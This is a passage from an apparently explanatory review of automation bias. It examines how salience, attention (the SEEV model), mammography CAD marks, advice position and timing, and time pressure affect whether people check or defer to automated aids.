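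In the other half, the gauges showed a problem but the computer had raised no alarm, which resembles the situation that leads to omission errors. Students who knew about the gauge readings usually acted on them. This suggests that students in the simulation missed unannounced events because they hadn't noticed the gauges, rather than because they took the lack of an alarm as proof that nothing was wrong.

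Risk affected how strongly students preferred to act. In the car scenario, they tended to pull over in a safe neighbourhood, even when the less reliable source reported the trouble, but had no preference in a dangerous one. In the nuclear scenario, they preferred to shut down the reactor in both versions, but more strongly when keeping it running could release radioactivity.

Skitka treats acting on the less reliable source as a departure from rationality, but it can be the right decision. Suppose the computer, which is right 80% of the time, reports overheating, and the gauges, which are right 90% of the time, do not. If their errors are independent and overheating was as likely as not beforehand, the probability that the core is overheating is

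(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31.

Shutting down is then the better choice if ignoring a real fault would be more than 2.25 times as harmful as a needless shutdown. A release of radioactivity would easily be that harmful. If overheating is rare, a real fault is less probable, and ignoring one would have to be correspondingly more harmful to justify a shutdown.

A preference for action may explain some of the commission errors in the simulation, but probably not all. Some of the aid's wrong directives were to press a different button from the one the instruments indicated, so students had to act whichever source they followed.

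### What the comparison can rule out

Skitka concluded that omission and commission errors both come from reduced vigilance. She found this encouraging because designers can make gauges more noticeable, whereas she thought a habit of devaluing gauges would be very difficult to correct.

Her argument by elimination leaves out one possibility. A student who has just stated what the gauges show has neither skipped nor misread them. The scenarios are therefore evidence against discounting, but they can't distinguish non-verification from looking-but-not-seeing. The later Berlin experiments with the simulated space capsule found both, and only one student in them knowingly overruled all the contrary readings.

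Another experiment in the same report gives a reason for caution about attributing commission errors to a failure to check the aid. It put 144 students through the flight simulation, alone or in pairs. Students told that they *could* check the aid's directives made an average of 3.84 commission errors out of six, and those told that they *must* check made 3.31, a difference that was not significant. Displaying the word "Verify" with each directive had no effect, nor did adding a co-pilot to help monitor the instruments. Only explaining the two kinds of error to students, along with the instruction to verify, reduced commission errors, to 2.59. If students were just failing to look, an order to look should have helped more. The researchers did not record where students looked, so they may have ignored the order, been too busy to obey it, or looked without taking in what they saw.

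The simulation and the scenarios also differed in at least five ways besides salience.

| Feature | Simulation | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Other work | Continuous tracking | None |
| Time | Gauge events lasted ten seconds | No stated limit |
| Finding the contrary evidence | Look away from the tracking task | Read it in the description |
| Reliability | Instruments perfect, aid "highly" reliable | An exact percentage for each source |
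| Decision | Press a button during the flight | Say what one would do |

The reliability of the gauges can't explain why students did better in the paper scenarios. The gauges were perfect in the simulation and at best 90% reliable in the scenarios, so students who weighed the sources sensibly should have made fewer commission errors in the simulation. The students in the simulation remembered that the gauges were always right, so ignorance of the gauges' reliability can't explain the difference either.

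How students learned about reliability could still matter. *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking, addresses two kinds of remedy, those that get people to consider the evidence themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the system is. The scenarios applied both at once. Someone who reads "80%" next to "90%" can just pick the larger number, and seeing the numbers change from one choice to the next shows her that they are what matters. People might discount a gauge more readily when they have only a vague idea of how good each source is.

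Workload and time limits are harder to rule out. The results from students without an aid show that these pressures didn't cause omission errors on their own, but the pressures may cause errors in combination with an aid. A busy student may stop checking the gauges only when an aid seems to be monitoring them. In the 1993 monitoring experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people over-relied on the automation only when they had other tasks to do.

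Workload could also cause discounting. Aviation Today suggested in 2000 that pilots may follow a wrong computer out of self-doubt, because a pilot who hasn't been watching events closely may assume he has fallen behind rather than that the machine is faulty. A student who glances up from the tracking task and sees a gauge that contradicts the aid might doubt her own reading in the same way. The scenarios gave students no reason for such doubt, so they can't show that it was absent from the simulation.

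Looking at the gauges took little effort because they were on the same screen as everything else, though students did have to take their eyes off a moving target. Looking would take more effort in a control room where the gauges are on another wall, which is one reason to be careful about applying the results there.

The report gives no way to rule out a difference between how people make a decision and how they describe it. For example, pilots in one study shut down a healthy engine after a false fire message. Aviation Today reported that the researchers had reminded them before the flight that five other indicators of fire were available. On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without further signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. If the researchers had used only the questionnaire, the pilots would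 have seemed free of automation bias.

The airplane scenario came from a full-flight simulation that Mosier, Palmer and Degani published in 1992. Aviation Today describes what appears to be the same study, in which 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of those with paper checklists. Automation seems to have made a large difference in the simulator, although the students showed no preference for it in the written scenario.

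Real consequences do not necessarily make people more careful. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites 2024 work by Klingbeil and colleagues in which users followed AI advice that contradicted clear evidence, despite negative consequences for themselves and others. The students in the flight simulation took real actions by pressing buttons, but they faced no such consequences because no aircraft depended on them.

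### Later work with the evidence in view

The term "automation bias" still covers more than one process. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as relying too much on automated output while discounting contradictory information, but also lists overlooked warning signs among the causes.

Medical images are a useful test because the evidence is on the screen along with the advice. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in MRI scans of knees. AI assistance raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, and the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. Those mistakes made up less than 2% of the readings, but they suggest that having the evidence in view does not eliminate automation bias.

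These mistakes need not involve discounting, because a scan is harder to interpret than the gauges in the scenarios. A clinician can look at a torn ligament and fail to recognise it. The pathologists studied by Rosbach and colleagues abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments. In those cases they had shown that they could interpret the image, but they may have been unsure of their answers.

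The information shown with the advice also matters. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people check AI-generated answers against a document. People relied on the answers more when they also had an explanation written by a language model than when they had only the document, and less when they had a tool called TopK. That name usually refers to the highest-ranked passages in a search. If the tool displayed such passages, the contrast makes sense, because passages from the document can expose an error, while a fluent explanation adds more automated output and may make checking seem unnecessary.

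Relying less on automation is not always an improvement, because people also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of cases and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to follow incorrect advice. These results fit the absence of a general preference for automation in the scenarios, but they don't measure whether people examined the evidence before deciding.

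### How to isolate salience

A better test would still use the simulator but change one thing at a time. Every student would have the same aid, the same perfectly reliable gauges and the same ten seconds to respond. Half would also do the tracking task. Within each half, some students would see the gauges as usual, and the others would see the relevant gauge flash at the same moment as the aid's message and just as brightly.

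If salience is the main cause of commission errors, flashing gauges should reduce them even while students are tracking. If workload is the main cause, removing the tracking task should reduce them even when the gauges don't flash. If flashing helps only students who aren't tracking, then prominent gauges are not enough for people who are too busy to use them.

The gauge would have to flash with every directive, right or wrong. If it flashed only when it contradicted the aid, it would act as a second alarm that students could respond to without reading the gauge. The aid should also sometimes recommend doing nothing, so that a preference for action isn't mistaken for deference to the aid.

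Another group could see the gauge reading printed in plain type beside the directive. This would make the reading easier to find without making it flash, but its new position would also make it more noticeable, so the experiment could not completely separate salience from effort. An eye tracker could record whether students looked at the gauge. If flashing drew their eyes to it but they kept following the aid, the remaining errors could not be due to a failure to look.

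## How making automated output more or less prominent changes errors

Designers can make an aid's output more prominent by having it flash, putting it near the user's line of sight, listing it first, or showing it before the other evidence. Any of these changes might lead people to make more errors when the aid is wrong. But most experiments on the subject also changed the information in the output, so their results mix the effects of salience and information.

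In the written scenarios where automated and other evidence were equally visible, people showed little sign of discounting a gauge they had just read. If that also holds outside written scenarios, errors depend largely on whether people look at the gauge, and psychologists have a fairly good model of where people look.

### What draws a person's eyes

Christopher Wickens, a psychologist who studies pilots' attention, and his colleagues began developing the SEEV model in about 2001. The letters stand for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, built the model into NASA software that simulates people operating complex equipment. They give the probability that an operator will look at a particular area, such as a panel of gauges, as

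*P* = *s* × *S* − *ef* × *EF* + *ex* × *EX* + *v* × *V*.

The capital letters measure properties of the display and the task, and the small letters are weights for how strongly each property influences the operator's attention.

*S* is the salience of an event on the display. Gore and colleagues score it from 1, for a change with no increase in brightness, to 4, for flashing. A display with no event has no salience, however large it is. *EF* is the effort of moving the eyes to the display from their current position. The software calculates it by dividing the angle of that movement by 90 degrees, up to a maximum of 1. *EX* is expectancy, or how often the information on the display changes, and the analyst sets it to none, low, moderate or high (0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1). *V* is the value of seeing the information. To calculate it, the analyst multiplies the importance of each current task by the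 display's relevance to that task, and adds up the results.

Suppose the shift supervisor at the nuclear plant is filling in a log when the false overheating message starts to flash 18 degrees to her right. The gauges that would reveal the error are 63 degrees to her right. Their readings change more often than the message does, so their expectancy is moderate and the message's is low. Protecting the core has an importance of 0.8, and filling in the log has an importance of 0.2. The gauges are fully relevant to the core and irrelevant to the log, so their value is 0.8. The message is half relevant to both, since she has to log alarms, which gives it a value of 0.5. The scores below use a weight of 0.25 for salience and 1 for everything else.

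| Display | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message, flashing | +1.00 | −0.20 | +0.33 | +0.50 | 1.63 |
| Message, steady | 0 | −0.20 | +0.33 | +0.50 | 0.63 |
| Gauges, steady | 0 | −0.70 | +0.67 | +0.80 | 0.77 |
| Gauges, flashing | +1.00 | −0.70 | +0.67 | +0.80 | 1.77 |

(The terms can add up to more than 1, so it is better to treat the result as a score than as a literal probability.)

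The flashing message scores 1.63 and the steady gauges score 0.77, even though the gauges rate higher on both expectancy and value. If the message didn't flash, the gauges would score higher. Moving the gauges next to the message would raise their score to 1.27, but the message would still get the first look. Making the gauges flash where they are would raise their score just above the message's. Any salience weight above about 0.03 gives the flashing message a higher score than the steady gauges, so the exact weight hardly matters here.

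SEEV is partly based on models of how an ideal operator would sample instruments, the standard Moray and Inagaki wanted researchers to use. An ideal operator would consider expectancy and value, and also effort to the extent that looking takes time from other work. She would consider salience only if designers reserved flashing for events that matter. Designers usually try to do this, so looking first at whatever flashes is a sensible habit, but it misleads the operator when the flashing message is false.

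The model predicts real eye movements well. Wickens, Sebok and colleagues compared it with pilots' scanning of a simulated Boeing 747 cockpit, and its predictions of how the pilots distributed their attention correlated at 0.85 with what they did. The correlations were above 0.95 for how quickly and accurately pilots noticed changes in the small indicators that show what the autopilot is doing. These correlations were calculated across conditions, and differences between conditions are easier to predict than one pilot's next glance.

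People can miss an alert even when it flashes. Steelman, McCarley and Wickens (2011), in *Modeling the control of attention in visual workspaces*, note that design guidance for warning systems emphasizes salience, but the task and the rest of the display also affect whether people notice an alert. Pilots, too, are known to miss inconspicuous signals. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) tested a version of the same attention model against 25 studies of how often pilots missed unexpected events.

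### Capturing attention, narrowing the search and staying silent

In the software, salience stops counting once the operator has looked at the event and detected it. The supervisor is now looking at the message, and the gauges are only 45 degrees away. The gauges score −0.50 + 0.67 + 0.80 = 0.97 and the message scores 0.33 + 0.50 = 0.83, so the model predicts that she will look at the gauges next. An alert that did nothing but capture her attention would delay the check by a moment, which matters only if she has very little time.

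She will skip the gauges altogether only if the alert also changes what she thinks she would gain by looking at them. If she thinks the message has settled the matter, she no longer expects the gauges to tell her anything new. Lowering the gauges' expectancy from moderate to low reduces their score to 0.63, and she stays with the message. Narrowing her search this way would leave the message unverified, and it depends on what she infers from the message as well as how it looks.

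A missing alert also works through expectancy. The supervisor expects little news from parts of the plant where the computer has raised no alert, just as mammogram readers expect little from unmarked areas. Nothing has captured her attention. Brighter alerts might even increase errors from missing alerts, because people who are confident they would have noticed an alert have more reason to draw conclusions from not seeing one.

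*Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) describes an accident that shows how much attention alerts can take up. In November 2010, an engine on Qantas Flight 32 broke apart after take-off from Singapore, and debris damaged many of the aircraft's systems. For more than 90 minutes, the pilots dealt with a stream of messages from the electronic monitoring system, which often directed them to repeat the same actions while a fuel leak put the aircraft further out of balance. They could plan their landing only after setting the messages aside and working out what still functioned. The messages reported real damage, so the pilots were not following a false alarm. They may also have kept returning to the messages because they were trained to, rather than because the messages were conspicuous.

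Mosier and colleagues also describe a case in which noticing an alert didn't help. In September 2007, a starter valve stuck open on American Airlines Flight 1400 and a cockpit light came on. The pilots weren't sure what the light meant and did not open the relevant checklist. When the engine fire alarm sounded moments later, it appeared to surprise the first officer, who had not realised that a stuck valve could cause a fire and would not have learned this from a brighter light.

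Experiments on cueing, in which a display points out where a target is, give more direct evidence of narrowing. In 1999 Michelle Yeh, Christopher Wickens and Jacob Seagull had people search simulated terrain for targets, using either a helmet-mounted display that overlaid symbols on the scene or a hand-held one. Cues helped people find expected targets but drew their attention away from unexpected ones elsewhere in the scene. The cues also told people where the target was, so they changed the information as well as its salience. Comparing faint and bright cues that pointed to the same place would have isolated the effect of salience.

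Trafton Drew, Corbin Cunningham and Jeremy Wolfe measured the narrowing with an eye tracker in 2012. Their 47 participants, who had no medical training, looked for a target hidden in visual noise. For some of them, an aid marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors. When the marks showed where a target might be, people did better overall but missed unmarked targets more often than people without the aid. They also looked at a smaller part of the image. This comparison again changed both salience and information, but the smaller search area is one cause of the misses, because people cannot easily recognise a small target where they haven't looked.

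### Cancers that the aid left unmarked

The best-known evidence on how missing alerts affect professionals comes from breast screening. The designers of the software that marks features on mammograms intended a mark only as a reminder to look at a feature, not as evidence about whether it is cancer.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, gave 20 readers the mammograms of 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer, along with the output of a CAD tool. The researchers chose cases so that the output was wrong for half of the cancers. The results surprised them, so they showed the same mammograms to 19 other readers without the output. These readers detected 46% of the cancers that the tool had left unmarked, compared with 21% for the readers who saw its output.

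Readers therefore missed 54% of these cancers without the aid and 79% with it. If the two groups were equally skilled, the aid accounts for (79 − 54) / 79, or about 32%, of the misses in the group that had it. The other misses would have happened anyway, because these cancers were hard to see. However, the groups may have differed in skill, since the researchers recruited the second group afterwards instead of assigning readers at random.

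The test also made the aid look worse than it would in a clinic, because the aid failed on half of the cancers in the test and would fail on a smaller share in practice. A reader using the aid can miss some unmarked cancers she would otherwise have found and still detect more cancers overall, if its marks help her find enough others. Alberdi and colleagues note in their 2009 paper that the aid can therefore shift risk from one group of patients to another, even when the average patient benefits.

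The study compared reading with the output to reading without it, so it did not isolate the effect of salience. It also can't show what readers did with the unmarked cancers. They may have searched less thoroughly, or seen a cancer and decided it was harmless because it was unmarked. The screening procedure prohibited one version of the second error, since readers who had already decided to recall a patient were not supposed to change their minds after seeing the marks. A record of decisions before and after the output appeared would show whether readers broke this rule, but not whether they put off deciding until they had seen the marks.

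Comparing different failures of the aid could help to separate the effect of distracting marks from the effect of having no marks. In *Automation bias in medical decision making* (2005), a conference abstract on this research, the cancers that the aid failed to detect include some where it marked other parts of the mammogram. Those marks could draw the reader's eyes away from the cancer. When an image has no marks, any extra misses must come from what the reader concludes from their absence, or from a general habit of searching less when the aid is on.

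Trust alone does not explain the aid's effect. The 2009 paper reports that the aid affected readers who said they distrusted it, and that people may turn to an aid they consider unreliable when a case is very uncertain and they have nothing better to go on. A faint shadow on a mammogram is such a case, whereas participants in Skitka's simulation had infallible gauges to consult. This difference is one reason to expect different mechanisms in the two tasks.

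The evidence that false marks led readers to recall healthy women was much weaker. This difference makes sense if readers err mainly by failing to look. When a reader looks at a false mark, she can see that it is wrong, but a missing mark doesn't prompt her to look where the cancer is. Experience probably also helps, since readers see many false marks and learn to dismiss them.

False marks can still cause misses, in a different way. Alberdi and colleagues describe a correct mark surrounded by a cluster of obviously false ones. The reader concludes that all the marks on the image are worthless, so she misses the cancer even though the aid made it more salient. Making all the marks brighter wouldn't help, because the false ones would become more prominent too.

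Readers are much more vulnerable to wrong advice when the aid classifies the image for them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggested ratings they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

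Some of that gap comes from correct suggestions helping readers, because the comparison is not with readers who had no suggestion. Even so, the contrast with false marks is large. A reader shown a mark knows where to look but must still make the judgement herself, whereas a suggested rating provides one. The difference between the two studies therefore comes mainly from the information readers were given, rather than the prominence of the rating.

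### Position and timing

Doctors who consult a diagnostic program usually see a ranked list of diagnoses, and the ones at the top are the easiest to notice. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a systematic review of 74 studies, includes the position of advice on the screen among the design features that can reduce automation bias. The effect of position alone is hard to measure because a program normally puts a diagnosis first for a reason.

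Berner, Maisiak and colleagues (2003), in *Clinician performance and prominence of diagnoses*, studied 70 trainee doctors who used a program called Quick Medical Reference. Each doctor listed possible diagnoses for four difficult cases, consulted the program however they liked, and then revised the list. The researchers counted a list as correct if it included the right diagnosis anywhere among up to 20 entries. They counted that diagnosis as prominent if the program ranked it in the top ten on the last screen the doctor saved. Eight screens were lost, leaving 272 consultations.

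Changes in the doctors' lists were related to whether the correct diagnosis was in the program's top ten. But doctors also held strongly to their initial diagnoses, and those who had already thought of the correct one were more likely to get the program to display it prominently, presumably because they had entered the symptoms that pointed to it. The position of a diagnosis on the screen therefore depended partly on the doctor's thinking, and the study cannot show how much it also influenced that thinking.

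Doctors may pay more attention to the first diagnosis than to the fifteenth because they believe that the program has ranked them well, rather than because the first is more prominent. A cleaner experiment would be to shuffle the list, tell doctors that the order means nothing, and check whether they still favour the diagnoses at the top. It should also include wrong diagnoses in prominent positions, since Berner and colleagues tracked only the right one. Their results are therefore much more relevant to whether doctors miss good advice than to whether they follow bad advice.

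Timing has a similar effect to position, because advice that appears first has no competition. Two laboratory experiments from 2022 on searching for rare cancers changed little other than timing. In the first, the aid's marks either appeared with the image or stayed hidden until the participant chose to see them. In the second, some participants had to search the image before the marks appeared. Searching first reduced misses overall, without increasing false alarms.

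The marks contained the same information in both arrangements, so information can't explain the improvement. Extra viewing time might, because people who search an image before seeing the marks have two opportunities to find the target. To rule this out, the researchers would need to give everyone the same total viewing time. When people had to ask for the marks, they did so in only 34% of trials. This is a problem for systems like the one in *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*, which show the aid's assessment of a location only if the reader probes it. Hiding the advice stops it from capturing attention, but readers have no reason to probe a location they don't suspect, so the aid can no longer alert them to what they overlooked.

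Delaying automated advice does not always improve accuracy. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (2015) tested 297 general practitioners on nine simulated patients. Some saw a list of possible diagnoses before they began to gather information. Others gave a diagnosis first and then saw which alternatives they could not yet rule out. Compared with doctors who had no support, those with the early list had 1.31 times the odds of a correct diagnosis (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66), an improvement of six percentage points in accuracy. Those with late support had 1.10 times the odds (0.88 to 1.37).

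The two intervals overlap substantially, so the trial shows that early support beat no support but is only weak evidence that it beat late support. The early and late lists also differed in content, because the late list depended on what the doctor had already found out. Still, early advice clearly does not always narrow a search. A list of several diagnoses gives a doctor more to ask about, unlike a mark on an image, which gives a reader one place to look. How the advice affects the search may matter more than how early or conspicuously it appears.

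Alberdi and colleagues warn that making people commit to an answer before they see the aid's output could add to time pressure, which might make the search worse again. The extra step would also not help readers who search the whole image but have become less willing to recall a patient when the aid has not marked the image.

### Boxes and graded highlighting

An aid that draws a box around one area and leaves another unmarked makes a sharp distinction between them, even if their suspicion scores differ only slightly. Soft highlighting instead varies the strength of each mark with the aid's confidence. In a 2017 study by Ronald Kneusel and Michael Mozer, people searching synthetic and natural images did better with soft highlighting than with boxes.

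Soft highlighting could help by reducing all three effects that a box can have. A faint mark captures less attention than a bright one, and the areas around it don't look as if the aid has cleared them. But soft highlighting also shows the user how confident the aid is, which a box does not. The experiment therefore supports soft highlighting as a design but doesn't show that it works because it is less salient.

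Confidence information on its own seems to have mixed effects. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people managed uncrewed vehicles with advice from an automated aid. Displaying the aid's confidence did not make their use of the advice more accurate or their decisions faster. In earlier experiments by Wiczorek and Manzey, people performed better with alarms that showed graded levels of likelihood than with simple on-or-off alarms. The results may differ because participants in the earlier experiments were also doing another task. People with less time to check advice may depend more on a quick indication of whether it needs checking.

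The same confusion between appearance and content can arise with AI-detection reports on student essays. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* uses reported AI-content rates of 7% and 87%, and suggests that such a number may anchor a teacher's judgement before she has assessed the essay in detail. Changing 7% to 87% changes the reported result, even if the type, colour and position stay the same. Printing 87% in red instead of black would change its salience, provided that teachers did not take red as a further sign of guilt.

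### The electronic checklist

The most often quoted result on prominent automation comes from a 1992 simulator study by Mosier, Palmer and Degani, the source of Skitka's airplane scenario. An electronic checklist suggested shutting down engine 1, although the instruments showed that engine 1 was recovering and engine 2 had worse damage. Of the crews using this checklist, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those using a paper one. The crews with the electronic checklist also discussed less information before deciding, which is consistent with a narrower search for information.

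The electronic checklist differed from the paper one in more than prominence, so the difference in results can't be attributed to prominence alone. The electronic version gave the crew what looked like a diagnosis based on the aircraft's own sensors, which they could reasonably treat as additional evidence. It also did some of the checking that crews with paper had to do themselves, and that checking would have led them to the contradictory readings. Its suggestion may also have carried more authority than a printed page. Comparisons between displays that command an action and displays that only report a status, such as those for aircraft icing, have the same problem.

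Round percentages like 75 and 25 could also come from very few crews, such as three out of four and one out of four. A version of the experiment that isolated salience would give every crew the same electronic checklist with the same suggestion, and change only its brightness or its distance from the engine instruments. If crews with the dimmer checklist still shut down the wrong engine about 75% of the time, the error would have to come from the checklist's suggestion or from the checking it did for them.

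## How a deadline changes what people check

The SEEV model of attention predicts where an operator will look next, but not how many times she can look before she has to act. If a shift supervisor has ten minutes to respond to an overheating alarm, a flashing message only delays her first look at the gauges, but if she has three seconds, the message may be all she sees.

A person is under time pressure when she has less time than she needs to inspect the evidence as fully as she otherwise would. Time pressure therefore depends on her habits as well as the time available. A ten-second limit puts pressure on a supervisor who normally reads six gauges, but not on a supervisor who only ever reads one.

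### Ways of coping with too little time

Psychologists studied deadlines long before they studied automation bias, mostly in choices between options that differ in several ways. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, an MIT study from about 2009 by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, lists the responses that this research most often describes. People process the same information faster (acceleration), give some information more thought than the rest (filtering), and ignore some of it (omission). They tend to ignore what they consider least important first, as Wright found in 1974 and Svenson, Edland and Slovic in 1990.

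People can read a gauge only so fast, so acceleration has a limit. Maule and Hockey reported in 1993 that people were less likely to rely on acceleration alone as a deadline became stricter.

A person short of time can also switch to a simpler strategy. She might decide on the most important piece of evidence alone, rather than weigh all of it and let several weak signs outweigh a strong one. In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (1988), Payne, Bettman and Johnson used simulations to compare shortcuts of this kind with a normative procedure that weighs everything as decision theory recommends. No shortcut did well in all conditions, but under time limits several were clearly more accurate than the normative procedure.

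Using less evidence can be more accurate when time is short. Suppose the supervisor has six gauges, each takes two seconds to read, and her procedure gives no answer until she has read them all. If she has to act after eight seconds, she can only guess, and she will be right half the time. Reading just the best gauge takes two seconds and might make her right 80% of the time.

Payne and colleagues also ran two experiments that traced how people reached their decisions. Participants' behavior corresponded significantly to the efficient strategies from the simulations, and they adapted well to time pressure. Their later book, *The Adaptive Decision Maker* (1993), explains the choice of strategy as a balance between effort and accuracy.

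But people do not always adapt to time pressure. Boussemart and colleagues also describe a tendency to lock into one familiar strategy, even a poor one. A supervisor who does this will use the strategy she has practised, whether or not it suits the time she has.

### What each response predicts

None of this research was about automated aids, so its implications for automation bias are inferences. The table applies these inferences to the false alarm at the nuclear plant.

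| Response to the deadline | What the supervisor does | Likely mechanism if she errs |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Reads all the gauges, but faster | Misperceiving or misremembering |
| Filtering | Reads the gauges, but thinks mostly about the message | Discounting |
| Omission | Reads the message and skips the gauges | Non-verification |
| Switching to one source | Acts on the source she considers best | Non-verification, if that source is the message |
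| Locking in | Does what she has practised | Whichever she was already prone to |

A deadline can make a person less prone to automation bias. If the supervisor considers the gauges more important than the aid's message, she will skip the message when time is short. To predict the effect of a deadline, an investigator therefore needs to know which source the person would check if she had time for only one.

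A salient message, such as one that flashes, may draw a person's attention before she considers what is important. If the deadline then leaves no time for a second look, the message keeps her from checking the computer's output, even though her opinion of the computer has not changed.

The prediction for discounting is less certain. A hurried supervisor may be less likely to dismiss a normal reading, because finding a reason to doubt the gauges takes time. But she may also have too little time to work out why two sources disagree, and quickly side with the one she generally trusts.

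If adjustment takes time, a deadline should increase anchoring on the aid, but only when the aid's figure comes first. If the supervisor starts from the computer's 700 degrees and adjusts by 40 degrees a second, she reaches the gauges' 300 after ten seconds, but only 500 after five. If she had already settled on 300 before she saw the computer's figure, a deadline would leave her closer to her own estimate.

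The earlier rule for when a check is worthwhile can also show why people might speed up under mild pressure and skip checks under severe pressure. If a check exposes a wrong diagnosis with probability *q*, it is worth making when

*q* × *p* × *L* > *k*,

where *p* is again the chance that the aid is wrong, *L* the avoidable loss and *k* the cost of checking. Suppose the aid is wrong once in ten times and a wrong repair wastes 120 seconds. A careful check takes 10 seconds and always exposes the error, so it saves an average of 12 seconds for a cost of 10. A hurried check takes 5 seconds and exposes 70% of errors, so it saves 8.4 seconds for a cost of 5. The hurried check is the better deal.

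Now suppose other alarms are waiting, so each second spent before the decision counts twice as much, while the time wasted on a wrong repair comes later and counts the same as before. The careful check now loses 20 and saves 12, and the hurried one loses 10 and saves 8.4. An operator who judges these quantities correctly will skip both checks, which would be sensible in her situation but would still let the aid's errors through.

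### Speed as a goal

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied the effect of emphasising speed in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Their 181 participants did the kind of tracking, map and gauge task that Skitka describes in her report to NASA. Participants held accountable for speed checked the automated aid less, and made more errors, than those held accountable for accuracy.

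This is direct evidence that people check less when speed is emphasised. But the comparison does not show which group changed its behaviour. Being accountable for speed may have made people check less than usual, or being accountable for accuracy may have made them check more.

Accountability for speed also differs from a deadline, which may prevent people from checking even when they want to. In Skitka's version of the task, ten seconds was enough for students without an aid to catch nearly every critical event, so a person who wants to respond quickly may have time to check but choose not to.

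Emphasising speed can also affect how people search. Jason McCarley reported in 2009 that people told to be fast rather than accurate inspected less of each luggage X-ray and made fewer and shorter fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot).

Many workplaces have no fixed deadline, but delay still makes outcomes worse. *When time is money*, a 1996 study, examined decisions under this kind of pressure. Participants generally adapted to it, but those who aimed for accuracy had a lower expected payoff than those who aimed to save effort, probably because their extra care lost more through delay than it gained through better choices. A manager who tells staff to check everything during a rush could cause the same problem if each check delays more important work.

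### Re-planning a missile strike

Boussemart and colleagues tested whether people use automation more when time runs short. Their participants, mostly MIT students, assigned missiles to missions. Each mission required particular navigation equipment and a particular warhead. Participants also had to consider the mission's priority, the missile's chance of hitting its target and how soon its ship was due back in port. They could make assignments by hand or use an automated planner, whose plans always met the fixed requirements but were usually not the best available.

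Everyone completed two five-minute scenarios. In one, new orders arrived after three and a half minutes and reversed the missions' priorities, which left 90 seconds to re-plan. The researchers recruited 18 people but analysed data from only 16, because software faults spoiled the data from the other two.

The odds of calling the planner were twice as high in the scenario with new orders (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). If half of the participants would normally call the planner, doubling the odds would raise that share to two-thirds, with a confidence interval of 54% to 77%. The number of calls did not differ significantly between the scenarios during the first three and a half minutes, before the new orders, so the extra calls were probably not due to one scenario being harder from the start.

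The deadline may not have caused them either. The new orders gave participants a second planning problem, which would have been a reason to call the planner again even with an hour left. To isolate the effect of time pressure, the researchers would have needed another scenario that reversed the priorities but left plenty of time to respond.

Participants who called the planner could still check its plan. In one of the three sequences of mouse actions that the researchers tracked, participants chose a criterion, called the planner and evaluated the match it proposed. The three sequences together covered about 85% of all interactions, and their frequency did not change significantly with time pressure. With only 16 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate change in strategy.

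Interviews after the experiment suggest that some participants stuck with the approach they started with. Several said they later realised they should have used the planner when the orders changed, but had been under too much pressure to think straight. The deadline kept them from relying on the planner when it would have helped. Others refused to use the planner at all, because they did not know the algorithm or thought they could do better by hand, and this group seemed to have the most trouble with the new orders.

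The participant who performed best under time pressure considered the planner's solution good enough. After the new orders arrived, he ran the planner and then improved its plan by reassigning a pair of missiles. Accepting most of the plan left him time to correct part of it. This strategy was safe because the planner never broke the fixed requirements. If it had sometimes assigned the wrong warhead, he would also have needed time to check for that.

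### Searching luggage in five seconds or ten

A stronger test of time pressure changes only the time limit, keeping the task and the aid the same. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, did this with X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a gun or a knife. Some participants had ten seconds per bag and the others had five. The analysis included 45 people, none of them professional screeners.

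Each participant judged 120 bags with an automated aid and 120 without one. Before each image appeared, the aid showed its verdict as a red or green circle. A frame in the same colour then stayed around the image, which made the verdict hard to miss. The aid was correct for 85% of the bags, and most of its errors were false alarms. The researchers told participants that the aid could produce both false alarms and misses, and that they should decide for themselves whether to follow it.

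To record how much people checked, the researchers showed the whole image for only a fifth of a second and then greyed it out. Participants used the mouse to move a window that uncovered about 6% of the image area at a time, so they could not inspect much of a bag without leaving a record.

In a simple model of visual search, people examine one item after another and stop when they find the target. If a bag contains a knife, they often find it before they have searched everything, but otherwise they keep looking until they are satisfied that nothing is there. A shorter time limit should therefore mostly shorten searches of harmless bags.

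Participants with ten seconds uncovered 22.7 percentage points more of the image when the bag held no weapon than when it held one. With five seconds, the difference was 16.8 points. The participants with five seconds made a larger share of their "no threat" decisions after an incomplete search, which is omission. On bags with a weapon, they uncovered about as much as people with ten seconds but did so faster, which is acceleration. They also missed more of those weapons, perhaps because they passed over some without recognising them.

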